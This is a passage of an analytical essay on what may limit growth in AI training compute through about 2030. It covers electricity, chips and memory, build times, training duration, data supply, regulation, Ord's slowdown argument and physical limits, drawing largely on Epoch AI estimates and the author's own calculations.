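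| Delays within the computer | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. So far, both have grown fast enough to reach its target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP on time. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would reach the target in late 2029, or by about September 2030 if it grew 3.2-fold a year (own calculations).

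Cost is now the larger obstacle. At the study's ratio of chips to compute, such a run needs about 22 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, 22 million would cost $1.1 trillion. If chips delivered 40 per cent more computation per dollar each year, the cost would fall to about $400 billion in three years (own calculations). This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which projects that the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars.

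### Electricity and grid connections

The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models at the time, had used 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but better chips, lower-precision numbers and longer training would together cut the power needed per FLOP by a factor of 24.

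The New Carlisle site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, so it has already reached the bottom of the study's range for 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, one site would have 6 gigawatts by around the end of 2028 (own calculation).

The study's estimate for the whole United States now looks too low. It projected about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres by 2030, up from about 3 at the end of 2023. OpenAI alone expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, although some of that may be in other countries.

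Finding enough electricity in the right place is harder than it looks from these totals. Few sites have a connection that can carry the large, steady supply a data centre needs. Developers can buy power directly from a nearby plant, but the plant's other customers may object. For example, two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because they thought Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. Building new gas or solar plants takes three to five years from the decision to expand.

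A national power shortage is more likely in the early 2030s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed by the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts. If each year installed compute grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40 per cent more efficient, AI would need an average of 477 gigawatts by about 2032, as much electricity as the United States produced in 2023 (own calculation).

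### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI identified memory and packaging as the most constrained parts of the supply chain in 2024.

Its central forecast was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for a single training run by 2030. If one run could use a quarter of the world's chips, the total would have to reach 400 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the total would reach 400 million in early 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or in 2030 if it doubled every year (own calculation). Supply can still jump, as it did when the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

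The machines that print the smallest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light, may set a later limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes there will be around 700 of them by 2031. If half of their capacity went into AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031. At the present growth rate, AI compute would rise from 10 gigawatts to about 325 by the end of 2031 (own calculation). The machines could therefore support the trend until about then, if memory and packaging kept up. After that, growth would need many more machines or much better chips.

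### Construction times

Larger investments also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

Delays slow the growth of compute if a developer waits to see whether one investment pays off before making the next. Suppose each investment triples the developer's compute. Compute grows threefold a year if the investments come a year apart, but only 1.7-fold a year if they come two years apart (own calculation).

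Companies can reduce this effect by building faster or committing earlier, and they are doing both. Some of the largest data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. The investors behind Anthropic's chip financing plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Committing early is riskier, because companies may have to pay for buildings and chips that they turn out not to need.

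### Longer training runs

Part of the growth in training compute has come from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, the largest runs would last a year by about March 2029.

Training runs much longer than a year make little sense while chips and algorithms improve quickly, because a competitor could start later with better ones and finish first. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, but that would require more money and power.

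Delays inside the computer set a more distant limit. During training, data must pass through a model's layers in order, and larger models need more steps. Developers can process more data at once, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves each update less and less. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would limit a training run of acceptable length to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the lower figure in about 2030 (own calculation).

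### Data

Developers train most efficiently when they increase a model's size and its data at about the same rate, so compute rises roughly as the square of the data. Fivefold annual growth in compute would require about 2.2 times as much data each year (own calculation). But the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of distinct text in 2024, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by only 50 per cent by 2030.

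At the low end of Epoch AI's estimates, a shortage of data would limit training to 6 × 10^28 FLOP, short of the 2030 target. *AI in 2030* argues that this shortage is surmountable because pictures, video and audio could roughly triple the supply, and AI systems can produce more data. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives a less optimistic forecast, in which natural text runs out around 2029. It also suggests that current training in reasoning may mostly draw out abilities that models already have.

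The main uncertainty is how much human text synthetic data can replace. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of human text would probably affect fields such as law or history more than programming. The shortage might not reduce total compute, because developers could use the same chips to generate data or serve customers.

### Deliberate restraint

Governments or laboratories could also slow AI compute on purpose. Unlike the other constraints, this one has no trend we can use to estimate a date. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, suggest that governments could restrict training runs above about 10^27 FLOP, because projects of that size are hard to hide. If the largest runs have kept growing at their past rate, they have already passed this threshold.

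Such a rule would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in five years (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu also point to England's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled both out for decades, and the government gave up in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think regulation is unlikely to prevent rapid economic growth from AI, although it might delay it.

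Their conclusion is about growth over several decades, so it does not rule out regulation causing the first slowdown. Export controls, for example, immediately affect who gets chips. American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But while chips are scarce, other customers will probably buy the ones China cannot, so the rules affect the world total less than China's share.

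AI companies might slow down voluntarily if their systems were too unreliable to use safely. Erdil and Besiroglu note that slowing down would then be in each company's own interest and would not require an international agreement. The effect on compute would depend on how long the slowdown lasted. A one-year pause in the largest training runs might not reduce chip orders, since companies could use the chips to run existing models.

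### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Even if developers can afford more compute, slower progress in AI capabilities could discourage them from buying it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+", referring mainly to capabilities.

His argument starts from how slowly a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the error takes a million times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 8.6 years (own calculation).

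Developers have found two other ways to use compute. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ord thought developers could increase this training about tenfold before it used as much compute as the initial training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He added in the same thread that reinforcement learning improves only some skills, so benchmarks may overstate general progress. The other way is to let a model think for longer before answering, but this raises the cost of every answer.

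*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that developers have twice found new uses for compute and may do so again. Algorithms also improve about threefold a year, and hardware about 1.4-fold. Together these improvements would raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if developers found no new uses and spending on AI stayed at a fixed share of the economy.

This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if spending slowed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead assume that investment in compute also drives better algorithms, perhaps because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model, growth in METR's time horizon (the length of task an AI system can complete) is proportional to growth in compute. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, horizons would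 take about 1.8 times as long to double (own calculation).

Another argument against Ord is that the value of AI may rise as fast as its cost. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, passing $47 billion. Its compute spending was growing only about fourfold a year. Revenue cannot keep growing at that pace for long, but its recent growth weakens the case for a slowdown in 2027. A slowdown closer to 2030 seems more likely, because by then the leading developers may no longer be able to increase their share of the world's chips.

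### Do distant limits matter to forecasts?

Erdil and Besiroglu call it "very unlikely" that physical limits would prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year. They estimate that physics allows 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, or about ten million times the present population.

Their figure requires better chips than present technology could ever provide. With the best possible CMOS chips and no more than 6 kelvin of warming, the Earth could support about 3 × 10^38 FLOP a year. That would be enough for 3 × 10^15 virtual workers (own calculation), so the argument still holds.

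Physics would not prevent explosive growth from starting, but such growth could not last long on Earth. If energy use rose as fast as output, at 30 per cent a year, waste heat would warm the planet by 6 kelvin in about 24 years (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu account for this kind of limit and estimate that energy and land would let output grow at least a hundredfold, even without gains in efficiency.

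They take ordinary obstacles more seriously, although they think each one is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The stock of factories and equipment, for example, would have to grow about twice as fast as it did in China's best years. If AI can automate nearly all work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even.

The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI progress will flatten near human level for reasons unrelated to ultimate physical limits. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, expects rapid improvement in chips, algorithms and training data to end. AI would then have to discover new knowledge through experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Some systems are also too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The author concludes that AI will probably be no more capable than a very intelligent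 person who knows everything humans know.

The argument about chips has become less convincing. It relies on forecasts that Moore's law would end around 2025, but AI compute has kept growing quickly because companies bought more chips as well as better ones. Commenters on the post also object that better algorithms must be possible, since people learn from far less data than AI systems do. The author admits that algorithms are the weakest part of the case.

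The argument that slow experiments will limit AI is stronger. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not refute it, because proving a theorem requires no experiments. But slow experiments limit how fast AI can gain new knowledge, not how well it can reason from what people already know, so they are not a reason to expect AI's intelligence to stop near human level.

The distance to the physical limits cannot settle this disagreement, because physics can permit growth that never happens. The Sun's light could power nearly 24 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI chips perform. But a forecast for the next ten years would hardly change if the universe's limit were a million times lower, because growth over that period depends on what investors will pay for and what suppliers can build.
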